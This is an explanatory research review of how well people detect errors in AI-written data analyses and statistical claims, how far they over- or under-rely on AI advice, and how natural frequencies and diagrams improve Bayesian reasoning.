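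Some criticisms were wrong. A real estate manager objected that the AI system should have used more of the data for testing than for training. It had built its models on 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%, which is only five or six weeks if the table has one row per week. A test set that small is a real weakness, but the manager's remedy would have left too little data to build a model. Virk and Liu quote invalid criticisms but do not count them, so their study gives no false-alarm rate. Every task also contained a flaw, so the study could not show how often participants would suspect one in a sound analysis.

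The paper itself contains a discrepancy that a careful reader can find without the data. It reports that participants identified 79 flaws, of which 72.2% involved technical content, 33.3% involved knowledge of marketing and 40.7% required neither. The categories overlap, so the percentages can add up to more than 100. No whole number of flaws out of 79 comes to 33.3%, since 26 would be 32.9% and 27 would be 34.2%. All three percentages fit a total of 54. Perhaps participants found 54 different flaws, some of them more than once. The discrepancy does not affect the main result.

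### Does a clearer layout help?

Virk and Liu suspected that participants overlooked the AI system's decisions because the decisions were buried in paragraphs, or because participants could not think of alternatives. They recruited another 18 people and gave them new AI answers to the same questions. All of the answers set out the method in separate steps, and half also listed two alternatives for each step. Nine people saw each version of each answer.

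| How the answer was presented | Participants who found the pricing flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text (first survey) | 5 of 10 |
| Separate steps | 8 of 9 |
| Separate steps with alternatives | 4 of 9 |

The samples are too small to rule out chance, though it is plausible that separate steps make a missing step easier to see and that a list of technical alternatives distracts from it. If layout made no difference, an exact test gives a 14% chance of a gap at least as large as the one between 5 of 10 and 8 of 9, and a 13% chance for the one between 8 of 9 and 4 of 9. Virk and Liu also report a substantial improvement from the steps alone for only the pricing flaw, and among dozens of flaws, a gap like this would probably appear somewhere by chance. The wording of the answers also differed between the two surveys.

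The alternatives did not have a consistent effect. On four of the eight tasks, the people who saw them found the most flaws, though the flaws were mostly unrelated to the alternatives. On three others, people found more flaws with the steps alone. For the forecasting task, one alternative was R-squared, the share of the variation in sales that a model accounts for, which runs from 0% to 100%. The text described R-squared as more intuitive than the mean squared error. This description pointed directly to what was wrong with the original answer, but Virk and Liu found that such hints often had little effect. Only some participants recognised a better alternative when they saw one, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained the difference.

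The study had no comparison group of data scientists, so it does not show how much the participants' lack of training held them back. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer or subtler mistakes. Most importantly for claims A and B, the flaws were in how the AI system approached a question, so the study did not test whether participants could notice a probability stated the wrong way round or a relative risk given without a starting risk.

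### Wrong figures in a chatbot's answer

A brief search for studies from 2025 and 2026 found none that measured whether people noticed a wrong relative risk, conditional probability or effect size planted in AI text. The closest was *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 90 people whose work involved data analysis rated ten statements about visitors to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). About two-thirds described themselves as beginners or intermediate in data analysis.

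Four of the ten statements contained errors modelled on common AI mistakes. Two misreported a figure that the program had calculated correctly. One of these said that the United States had "over 2,000 times" as many visits as Colombia, when the calculated ratio was 1,844. The other two were wrong because the program had left out a filter. One of these reported the share of visits by people aged 45 to 70 that came through email, but the calculation covered all ages.

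Thirty people saw only the statements. Another 30 also saw the program's code and the results it printed. (The remaining 30 saw explanations in which the errors were already marked in red, so their ratings do not measure unaided detection.)

| What participants saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Statements, code and printed results | 2.40 | 0.03 |

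People who saw only the statements rated the wrong ones as slightly more accurate than the correct ones. They had no data and nothing in the text to check the figures against, so this does not show a lack of skill. On average, they leaned towards believing the statements instead of choosing the middle of the scale.

Two of the statements counted as wrong may have been true. Law and colleagues took their statements from an earlier experiment in which all ten were correct. They describe changing the wording of the two statements with misreported figures, but for the two with missing filters they describe changing only the code and explanations. If they left the wording of those two unchanged, people without an explanation were rating true statements that the researchers counted as wrong. For people who saw the code, the fault was that the calculation did not support the statements.

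The code clearly helped, even though 16 of the 30 people who saw it had no coding experience or were beginners. Their average rating of wrong statements was close to zero, but the study doesn't report how many people spotted each error. The average could mean that half spotted each error and half did not, or that most were unsure. Some people did miss errors, including one who wrote that the facts mostly matched the code's results. To find the misreported ratio, a reader has to locate 1,844 in the printed results and compare it with 2,000. To find the missing filter, they have to notice that a line of code is absent.

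At the end, participants rated how reliable the chatbot's facts were overall. Those who had seen the code gave a rating of 1.80 on the same scale of −3 to +3, although four of the ten statements they had just read were wrong. Experience alone may not correct this impression. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI system that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time when nobody told them the right answers.

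### Analysts who can open the data

People can detect more kinds of error when they have access to the data. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 employees of a large software company check the work of OpenAI's Code Interpreter, a version of ChatGPT that writes and runs code. The participants were mostly programme managers and engineers. All had experience of data analysis, but 13 knew no more than the basics of programming. For each task, they could read the AI system's explanation and code, and sort and filter the data at every stage of the calculation. Eight of the ten analyses contained mistakes that the system had made by itself.

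In 41 of the 52 checks, participants began by asking what method the AI system had used. When they noticed a possible problem, they often turned to the data to see whether the result made sense. Several first suspected an error because of their general knowledge. One questioned a list of Bollywood films because it included *Jurassic World*, and another thought that 2,800 flights in a day sounded like too many. Participants also tended to notice errors sooner when the AI system had stated its assumptions. In one task, it stated its incorrect assumption that a column labelled "2021" held each hotel's rank in that year, and two people caught the mistake from that sentence.

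Relying on the AI system's explanation could also mislead people. In a task about returned orders, the system counted units returned instead of different products. One participant used its explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like, and accepted the answer when it matched. A doctor who checks claim A by copying the sensitivity has the same problem.

One of the mistakes had the same form as claim A. The AI system was asked to break down shows by language and genre, and it divided by the wrong total. Suppose 30 of 100 comedies are in Hindi, and there are 60 Hindi shows altogether. Then 30% of comedies are in Hindi, but 50% of Hindi shows are comedies. Five people checked this analysis, and only two noticed any problem, according to the step-by-step records in the paper's appendix. Another participant checked whether the percentages in a column added up to 100. That is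 a sensible check, but whichever total the system uses, either the rows or the columns of a table like this will add up to 100%, so the check works only for someone who knows which of them should.

Gu and colleagues wanted to describe how people check an analysis and did not report a detection rate, but their appendix allows a rough count. Participants noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 checks of flawed analyses (72%) and in 6 of the 13 checks of correct ones (46%). These percentages count suspicions rather than final verdicts, so they are not true hit and false-alarm rates. A participant may have cleared a correct analysis after looking at the data, or suspected the wrong problem in a flawed one. Still, because participants also suspected a problem in nearly half the checks of correct analyses, the 72% alone would overstate how well they could tell flawed analyses from correct ones.

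Participants worked slowly, checking an average of 2.4 analyses in about 40 minutes, or roughly 17 minutes each, though they were also describing their thoughts aloud. A practice task containing an error had already made them wary of errors. The analyses consisted of counts, averages, rankings and percentages, so Gu and colleagues did not test whether people can verify statistical models or hypothesis tests.

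### Journal reviewers and planted errors

People with training and practice in reviewing can still miss most errors. In an experiment published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues added nine major errors to each of three reports of randomised trials, and the medical journal *BMJ* invited 607 of its peer reviewers to assess them. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on scientific publishing, reviewers found on average between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine errors, which is about 30%. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an experiment with the same design in which nearly a quarter of reviewers found one error or none.

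The number of errors found varied more between reviewers than chance would explain. For the paper in which reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, the standard deviation was 1.9. If all reviewers had been equally likely to find any given error, and had found each error independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been at most 1.36. Some reviewers must have been more skilled, more thorough, or more inclined to list everything they noticed.

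A reviewer who found few of the errors might still have rejected the paper. Someone who has found three serious errors in a trial has enough reason to recommend rejection and may not look for the other six. An overseer can also stop early when deciding whether to use a whole report, but not when correcting it. The published summaries of the experiment do not include the number of sound passages that reviewers mistakenly criticized.

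*Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes a trial in which doctors in training reviewed papers that each contained ten planted errors in biostatistics and research methods. A study of AI oversight could use the same method. Researchers could plant claim A and similar sentences in an otherwise correct AI-written report, then ask readers to mark each wrong sentence and explain the error.

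The report would need many correct claims as well as planted errors. Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of the wrong claims and 4 of 20 correct ones. The estimated false-alarm rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44%. If the true rate is 6%, reversing the flagged claims would leave fewer errors than accepting every claim whenever more than about 9% of the AI system's claims were wrong. If the true rate is 44%, more than 42% would have to be wrong. With only 20 correct claims, the researchers could not tell whether this reviewer would improve a report in which one claim in five is wrong.

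## Do people weigh a statistical claim differently when an AI makes it?

Suppose a laboratory test and an AI system both report that a patient has an infection, and both are right equally often. If each report adds the same amount of new evidence, each should change the doctor's estimate of the chance of infection by the same amount. People over-rely on the AI system when they give its report more weight than its accuracy justifies, and under-rely on it when they give it less. Researchers have found both errors, sometimes in the same people.

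The experiments measured how far people moved towards an AI system's answer. They did not ask anyone to find a mistake in a statistical text. An overseer who reads a claim like claim A and can't tell whether it is right also has to decide how far to move towards it.

### Accepting wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer specialist questions with a model's help on subjects they knew little about. Each person answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, discussed the question with the model, and then revised their estimate. The researchers name the model as GPT-3.5 in the published paper, but also mention GPT-4 in a longer version. Both models date from 2023.

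Participants chose the right answer 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after the conversation, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's initial answer. The model was initially wrong on one question per participant, or 192 in total. Participants got 72 of these right, so they rejected about 38% of the model's wrong answers. Their overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right ones. At these rates, a participant answering 100 questions would correct 9 of the model's 25 errors but reject 13 of its 75 right answers, leaving 71 correct.

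So the same people accepted most of the wrong answers and rejected too many of the right ones. Even the 38% may overstate their ability. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so the participant only had to agree with it. In 40 others, participants drew contradictions out of the model or pieced the answer together from several replies, which works only if the model contradicts itself when it is wrong.

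Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis these participants did better on the questions the model had got wrong. They also moved less towards the model's answer. Someone who began at 50% would have ended at about 74% after reading both arguments, compared with 83% without them. Because the model was usually right, this extra caution left their probabilities further from the truth on average.

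### When checking increases confidence in an error

People might do better with more time and independent sources. Recchia and colleagues tested this in a second study with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4 and could use the internet for about 20 minutes, but not another AI system. They knew that the answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time"; as in the first study, 75% were right.

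Participants who saw GPT-4's answers scored 74%, or 73% if they also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing any AI answers, scored 73%. Two of those ten scored about 90%, higher than anyone who had seen the AI's answers, but ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers lowered scores.

Participants were on average more confident in the model's answer after the research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

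That reasoning is partly sound. Suppose a person thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and that 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 30% of the time and never cast doubt on a right one. Out of 100 such answers, the research would expose 7.5 of the 25 wrong ones, leaving 17.5 wrong answers and 75 right ones. When the research finds no problem, the answer is therefore right in 75 of 92.5 cases, or 81%. The person should become more confident after finding nothing, though the answer will sometimes be wrong.

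But if people judge the strength of their evidence correctly, research will on average lower their confidence in wrong answers. In the same example, confidence in a wrong answer rises to 81% in 70% of searches and falls to zero in the other 30%, for an average of 57%. Participants' confidence rose, so they must have given supporting details too much weight or looked for the wrong things. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Another possible explanation, which they did not test, is that the web also has misleading material about questions that mislead a language model. The model got only 12 of the 48 questions wrong, so a few such questions could have a large effect.

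The model's list of research questions did not help, perhaps because too few of its suggestions were useful. Experts judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. An overseer who asks an AI system how to check its own claim may get similarly poor advice. However, neither study's questions were specifically statistical. Recchia and colleagues also caution that the bias may be weaker where checking is easier, for example when the judges are experts.

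### Explanations make wrong advice more persuasive

Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested people with more relevant knowledge, 257 Chinese medical students in their clinical years. Each student worked through 15 cases, each with five possible diagnoses. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among the diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then revised their division. The advice was right in 73.4% of cases. Half of the students saw only the advice, and the other half also saw the reasons for it.

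| Average probability given to the correct diagnosis | Advice only | Advice with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% |

According to this table, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The paper's abstract gives 4.3 and 4.6 points, and the text beside the table gives 6.0 and 4.4. The text also reports an average gain of 3.2 points, which fits its figures (0.73 × 6.0 − 0.27 × 4.4 = 3.2). The abstract's figures would give a gain of only 1.9. In all three versions, explanations made both right and wrong advice more persuasive. If the effects stayed the same size, explanations would lower average accuracy only for an AI that was right less than about half the time. However, a hospital may care more about the cases made worse than about the average.

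Wrong advice from the AI did the most harm to students who had started with the right diagnosis. Before seeing the advice, they gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 79.9%. They lowered this to 35.7% after seeing the advice alone and to 21.3% after seeing it with reasons.

Bayes' rule shows whether this was too large a change. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses, it names any particular wrong diagnosis 6.75% of the time. Take a student who puts 80% on diagnosis A and the remaining 20% on B, and suppose the AI recommends B:

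P(A | AI says B) = 0.80 × 0.0675 ÷ (0.80 × 0.0675 + 0.20 × 0.73) = 0.054 ÷ 0.200 = 27%

This is the lowest figure that Bayes' rule allows for such a student. If some of the remaining 20% had gone to other diagnoses, B would have started with less support and A would keep more than 27%. The students who saw only the advice ended above this minimum, so they may have reacted reasonably. Those who also saw reasons ended below it. They could justify this only by treating the explanation as further evidence that the AI was right, but in these cases the AI was wrong and its explanation was fluent anyway.

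### Discounting a sound result

The clearest example of under-reliance comes from an experiment in *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed. In late 2025, 372 Danish primary care physicians read descriptions of six patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative result and revised their estimate. The researchers told half of the physicians that the result came from a dipstick, a common urine test, and the other half that it was an AI tool's prediction. The tool was hypothetical and not a language model. Both groups read that the result had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

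The dipstick result changed the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average. The AI result changed them by 7.6 points, or 41%, less. In the AI group, 34% of physicians practically ignored the tool, changing their estimate by less than three points for at least four of the six patients, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. The physicians had guessed slightly lower accuracy figures for the dipstick than the researchers then gave them, so they had not overrated it beforehand.

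The size of the discount depended on whether the result was positive or negative. A positive result occurs in 80% of infected patients and 40% of uninfected ones, so it doubles the odds of infection. A negative result occurs in 20% of infected patients and 60% of uninfected ones, so it divides the odds by three. A physician who starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) should therefore move to 67% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one. Applying the average weights that Huang and colleagues estimated to the same starting point gives the following figures.

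| Result | Bayes' rule | Labelled as dipstick | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

With the AI label, physicians moved their estimates 15 points in either direction, as if positive and negative results were equally informative. Huang and colleagues suggest that medical training explains the difference, because doctors learn that a negative dipstick helps to rule out infection but have no such rule for a new tool. On this account, the physicians in the dipstick group already knew how to read the test, and did not work out the right answer from the sensitivity and specificity either.

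Giving less weight to the AI tool's result could affect treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to change their minds after a negative result from the tool than after a negative dipstick test.

Huang and colleagues argue that a perfect Bayesian would treat the two labels identically, but this is true only if both results add the same amount of new information. They told physicians that the AI tool used the patient's medical history, including past diagnoses and prescriptions. The physicians had just read about the patient's other illnesses and current prescriptions, and had presumably considered them in their first estimate. A dipstick would give them new information from the patient's urine. Physicians could therefore rationally give the AI tool's result less weight, although this doesn't obviously explain why negative results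 lost so much more weight than positive ones.

A general discount would not protect anyone from claim A either. Suppose a doctor believes that 1% of people are ill and reads that a positive result means a 90% chance of illness. If the doctor raises that 1% estimate by 41% less than the claim suggests, the new estimate is about 53%, more than six times the correct 8%. The same discount would also distort every correct claim in the report.

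### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI system's claim may draw on evidence that the overseer has already used. To test whether physicians allow for this, Huang and colleagues showed them three more patients, each with a dipstick result and an AI prediction that agreed with it. Half of the physicians read that the AI tool had not used the dipstick result, and the other half read that it had, with a reminder for every patient.

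For some physicians, the AI tool now had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so a positive prediction tripled the odds of infection. A positive dipstick still doubled them. If the two results are independent, together they multiply the odds by six, and a physician who began at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) should go up to 60%. If the AI tool's prediction already takes full account of the dipstick result, the odds should only triple, and the physician should go up only to 43%.

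The physicians changed their estimates by almost the same amount whichever description they had read. Perfect Bayesians with the same starting estimates would have moved 7.3 percentage points less when the evidence overlapped than when it was independent. The researchers call this correlation neglect. On average, the physicians multiplied the odds by about 3.1 after overlapping positive results, when 2.4 was justified, and by about 3.0 after independent ones, when 4.2 was justified. They seem to have used one intermediate weight for both situations, rather than all counting the dipstick twice in full.

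The same problem may explain a puzzling result in radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease. The system was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists moved their estimates towards it but became no more accurate on average. They did better when the system was confident that there was no disease and worse when it was unsure. (The patient's clinical history, which the system did not have, did improve their accuracy.)

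Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI system too little weight. In the model that best fits the radiologists' answers, AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8. But underweighting alone cannot make anyone less accurate, because adjusting an estimate too little in the right direction is still better than not adjusting it. The loss of accuracy therefore requires another error. The best explanation Agarwal and colleagues found is that radiologists treated the AI estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

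Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a faint shadow on the X-ray is three times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. A radiologist who sees the shadow should raise the odds of disease from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. An AI system that detects only the same shadow also reports 25%. Its report adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 25%. Someone who counts it as new evidence will triple the odds again and reach 50%. With the low weight that the radiologists actually gave the AI system, the estimate rises to 31%. Under-reliance reduces the error from double-counting, so training radiologists to trust the AI more without teaching them about the overlap could make some of their readings worse.

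### What might reconcile the findings

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can be identified by comparing them.

| Experiment | People | What the AI supplied | Pay for accuracy | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Freelancers, mostly without specialist knowledge | Written answer with reasons | For the later participants | Accepting wrong answers |
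| Khanna and colleagues | Medical students | Diagnosis or probabilities, half with reasons | Yes | Over-reliance, especially with reasons |
| Huang and colleagues | Primary care physicians | Positive or negative result | No | Under-reliance, counting overlap twice |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists | Probabilities | For some | Under-reliance, counting overlap twice |

**Explanations** are the best-supported factor, because Khanna and colleagues assigned them at random. People relied too little on AI systems that gave only a result and too much on those that wrote in sentences and gave reasons. Chatbots write this way, so over-reliance may be the greater danger with claims A and B. But explanations cannot fully account for over-reliance, since by the researchers' measure the medical students relied too heavily on the AI even without them.

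No experiment compared beginners and experts on the same task, so expertise is only a possible explanation. Qualified doctors have their own judgement to defend, unlike freelancers researching Lojban, but the medical students readily gave up correct diagnoses. The Danish physicians who used the AI tool had similar records of prescribing antibiotics to those who ignored it, but more often worked in clinics that relied on email and video consultations. This suggests that comfort with technology matters more than clinical skill, though it is only a correlation.

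**Familiarity** could explain the Danish result without any special distrust of AI. The dipstick was an old test and the AI tool was a new one, so the experiment varied novelty and the use of AI together. A third group, given an unfamiliar laboratory test with the same accuracy, would have separated the two effects. Some physicians objected to AI itself (one wrote "I don't trust AI yet"), but others might have been just as wary of a new chemical test. The physicians also saw the tool only briefly and never learned whether it had been right. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence that radiologists reject AI information less often as they receive feedback, though they still reject some of it.

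**Stated accuracy** seems a weaker explanation. The Danish physicians had exact figures and still gave the AI less weight than the dipstick, while Recchia's participants knew only that the model was usually right and relied on it heavily. Perhaps people agree more readily with a tool described as "usually right" because "sensitivity 80%, specificity 60%" reminds them that it makes mistakes. This is conjecture, because neither experiment varied the wording.

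The effect of high **stakes** remains largely untested. Paying the radiologists for accuracy did not significantly change how AI assistance affected them, and Recchia's later participants grew more confident in wrong answers despite a bonus of $15 for each correct one. But a bonus is very different from responsibility for a patient, and the cases in all these experiments were invented or already closed.

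## Why do natural frequencies make conditional probabilities easier, and by how much?

An overseer who can calculate a positive predictive value can check an AI system's figure instead of deciding how far to trust it. Natural frequencies, which are counts of people that reflect the base rate, make the calculation easier, and researchers have been testing them for thirty years. Participants had to solve problems like the one behind claim A or read the answer off a diagram, but none had to find an error in a finished text.

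### Where the arithmetic goes

To get from the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate in claim A to the chance of illness after a positive result, a reader has to subtract the base rate from 100%, multiply twice, add the two products and divide. In natural frequencies, the same information reads: "Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill. Of those 10, 9 test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 test positive." Only the two counts of positive results matter:

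P(ill | positive) = ill and positive ÷ (ill and positive + healthy and positive) = 9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8.3%

The reader no longer has to do the subtraction or either multiplication, because whoever wrote the counts has already done them. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) gives this as the reason natural frequencies help.

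The short formula does not include the base rate, and a reader can safely ignore it because the two counts already reflect how many ill and healthy people there were to test. At a base rate of 10%, for example, the counts would be 90 and 90 instead of 9 and 99. The sensitivity and the false-positive rate would still be 90% and 10%, so a reader who forgot the base rate could not tell from them that anything was missing.

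### Counts that have lost the base rate

Some counts are not natural frequencies. A writer might restate claim A as "90 of every 100 ill people test positive, and so do 10 of every 100 healthy people". These are whole numbers of people, but each group now has 100 members, whatever its real size. The table shows the result a reader gets by applying the short formula to each format.

| Format | Ill people | Healthy people | Result of the short formula |
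|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 90% positive | 10% positive | 90 ÷ (90 + 10) = 90% |
| Counts per 100 in each group | 90 of 100 positive | 10 of 100 positive | 90 ÷ (90 + 10) = 90% |
| Natural frequencies | 9 of 10 positive | 99 of 990 positive | 9 ÷ (9 + 99) = 8.3% |

Restating the counts per 100 makes the ill group ten times larger and the healthy group about ten times smaller, which removes the base rate and produces the same wrong figure as claim A. In *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, Brase and Hill (2015) likewise argue that percentages destroy the nesting of one group inside another. Hoffrage and colleagues add that "1 of 10" on its own is not a natural frequency, because a natural frequency has meaning only in relation to the other counts and the size of the whole group. Replacing "90%" with "9 out of 10" in claim A would therefore not help.

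The writer also has to choose a large enough group. In a bowel cancer problem that Hoffrage and colleagues describe, 0.3% of people have the disease, the test detects 50% of cases, and 3% of healthy people test positive. Among 1,000 people, 3 would be ill and 1.5 of them would test positive. Among 10,000, 15 ill people and about 299 healthy people would test positive, so a person who tests positive has a 15 in 314 chance of having cancer, or about 5%.

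### How many more people get it right

Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave the bowel cancer problem to two groups of 24 doctors. Only one of the doctors who saw percentages came close to the right answer, and their estimates ranged from 1% to 99%. Of the 24 who saw natural frequencies, 16 got it right. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage first reported the effect in 1995, when almost half of the students who received natural frequencies found the answer.

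Averages over many studies are lower. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites the main result of a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which pooled the results of earlier studies. In that analysis, 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. That is six times as many people, but only 20 more in every 100, and 76 in every 100 still failed with natural frequencies.

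Scores vary with the people tested. According to Brase and Hill, participants do better if they come from more selective universities, if researchers pay them, and especially if the pay depends on correct answers. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how a new group of readers would do. The advantage of natural frequencies is more stable, and Brase and Hill found it across these groups.

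Natural frequencies also help with harder problems. Hoffrage and colleagues gave medical students problems with two or three tests, three possible test results or three possible diseases, and natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers by an average of 37 percentage points. The psychologist Dominic Massaro had doubted in 1998 that counts would help once a patient had taken two tests.

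### Why most people still fail

Weber and colleagues studied what people do with the counts they receive. They gave 180 German university students, most of them training to teach mathematics, two problems each. Students had to find the share of people with fresh needle marks who are addicted to heroin in one problem, and the share of drunk drivers who cause an accident in the other. Each student received one problem in probabilities and the other in natural frequencies, and had to write down every calculation.

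In almost half of the problems given as counts, students turned the counts back into probabilities. For claim A, a student who did this would read "10 of 1,000" as 1%, "9 of 10" as 90% and "99 of 990" as 10%, and would then need Bayes' rule after all.

| Problem given in | Student calculated with | Share of those problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 51% | 61% |
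| Natural frequencies | Probabilities | 49% | 9% |
| Probabilities | Natural frequencies | 18% | 53% |
| Probabilities | Probabilities | 82% | 13% |

Whether students calculated with counts or probabilities mattered much more than which of the two they were given. Of every 100 problems given as counts, students got about 64 wrong, and in about 45 of those they had converted the counts to probabilities. Conversion doesn't explain all the errors, because students who kept the counts still got 39% of their answers wrong.

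Students chose their own method, so those who kept the counts may have already been better at such problems. This is less likely because the stronger group of students did not use counts more often. Those training to teach in academic secondary schools answered 50% of problems correctly and used counts on 32%, while the others answered 21% correctly and used counts on 35%.

The 49% is probably too high for most of the studies in the meta-analysis. Weber and colleagues asked for a "proportion", which a student can give as a percentage, whereas researchers usually print "___ out of ___" after the question. Weber's team also had every student draw or consult a tree diagram, which German schools teach with probabilities on the branches.

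Weber and colleagues suggest that people convert counts to probabilities out of habit. In a 1942 experiment, Luchins taught people a complicated way to measure out water with three jars, and most of them kept using it when a much simpler one would have worked. Or students may regard counts as not quite proper mathematics. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, but they call for different remedies. Practice with counts would help if the problem is habit, while students who doubt that counts are proper mathematics would need reassurance from a teacher.

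Wording can also cancel most of the benefit. With counts, 51% of students solved the heroin problem but 22% solved the driving problem, barely more than the 19% who solved it with probabilities. Weber and colleagues attribute the driving problem's low score to its more complicated sentence structure.

Other people keep the counts but divide by the wrong one. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), many of those who failed a similar driving problem answered "55 out of 10,000". They had the right number of drunk drivers who had accidents, but divided it by all 10,000 car trips instead of the 555 with a drunk driver. The same mistake in claim A would give 9 out of 1,000, or 0.9%.

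### Readers who are less at ease with numbers

Chapman and Liu tested whether counts help everyone. They gave 346 American college students the driving problem and a problem about a prenatal test, one in each format. They also measured the students' numeracy (skill with basic probabilities and numbers) with 11 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the more numerate half and the less numerate half.

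| | Prenatal test | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| More numerate, probabilities | 1 | 7 |
| More numerate, natural frequencies | 27 | 31 |
| Less numerate, probabilities | 0 | 1 |
| Less numerate, natural frequencies | 7 | 10 |

Counts added about 25 percentage points for the more numerate students and 7 to 9 for the others. Chapman and Liu conclude that people need a certain level of numeracy before counts can help them much. They cite an earlier study in which Bramwell and colleagues gave the prenatal problem to obstetricians, midwives, pregnant women and the women's companions. Only the obstetricians did better with counts.

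Later studies cast doubt on this threshold. Brase and Hill reused Chapman and Liu's problems and found that numerate people did better and that counts helped, but did not find that counts helped numerate people more. A study of doctors and patients had the same result. The difficulty of the text may explain why findings differ. In Johnson and Tubau's experiments, counts helped only the more numerate when the text was long and difficult, but helped both groups when it was simpler. The apparent threshold may also depend partly on how the benefit is measured. In the driving problem, counts made the more numerate students about four times as likely to succeed and the others about ten times as likely, although the second ratio starts from a score of 1% and is very imprecise.

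Whichever view is right, at least 90% of the less numerate college students failed with natural frequencies. Overseers without a degree might do worse.

Frequencies can even be the worse format when the reader has no probabilities to combine. Joslyn and Nichols found in 2009 that people understood weather forecasts better as probabilities than as frequencies. Restating "a 90% chance of strong wind" as "9 times in 10" saves no arithmetic, and the reader has to work out what the ten times are.

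### What diagrams and teaching add

Visual aids raise scores in both formats. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) cites the averages from the 2017 meta-analysis. With probabilities, the average share of correct answers was 4% without a visual aid and 26% with one. With natural frequencies, it was 24% without and 47% with. People therefore did about as well on probabilities with a visual aid as on natural frequencies without one, though this comparison is rough because the averages come from different studies with different participants.

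A tree for claim A starts with 1,000 people, branches into 10 ill and 990 healthy, and then branches again by test result. A two-by-two table of the same counts also shows the total of 108 positive results, which a reader of an ordinary tree has to add up. Double trees and net diagrams, which are newer designs, also show this total. When Kunzelmann and colleagues gave advanced medical students versions with every relevant figure filled in, so that they only had to find the right one, the students solved 70% to 73% of the problems with probabilities and 80% with natural frequencies.

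Teaching can have an even larger effect, and what people learn with counts seems to last longer. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer in which almost nobody could solve the problems beforehand. Some participants learned to insert probabilities into Bayes' rule and got about 60% of answers right straight after training. Others learned to draw trees or grids of counts and got 75% to 90% right. Five weeks later, the group taught Bayes' rule had dropped to about 20%, while the group taught to use counts had kept its gains. However, people can evidently remember the formula if they have a reason to practise. When the researchers offered a reward for good performance, people trained in Bayes' rule stayed at about 70%, and some of them said they had revised.

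A one-hour class for medical students had a similar but weaker result. Two months later, 47% of those who had learned to use counts solved a problem, compared with 16% of those who had learned the formula. In a trial with 515 students of law and medicine, all four courses improved results, but students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. Training might therefore raise overseers' average skill but also widen the gap between them.

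These results help interpret some often-quoted figures about 160 gynaecologists, from a 2007 article by Gigerenzer and others. Hoffrage and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, report that 21% of the gynaecologists answered correctly with probabilities and 87% with natural frequencies. This description implies that the format alone produced the gain, but the same figures are also quoted as scores before and after a training session in which the doctors learned to translate percentages into counts.

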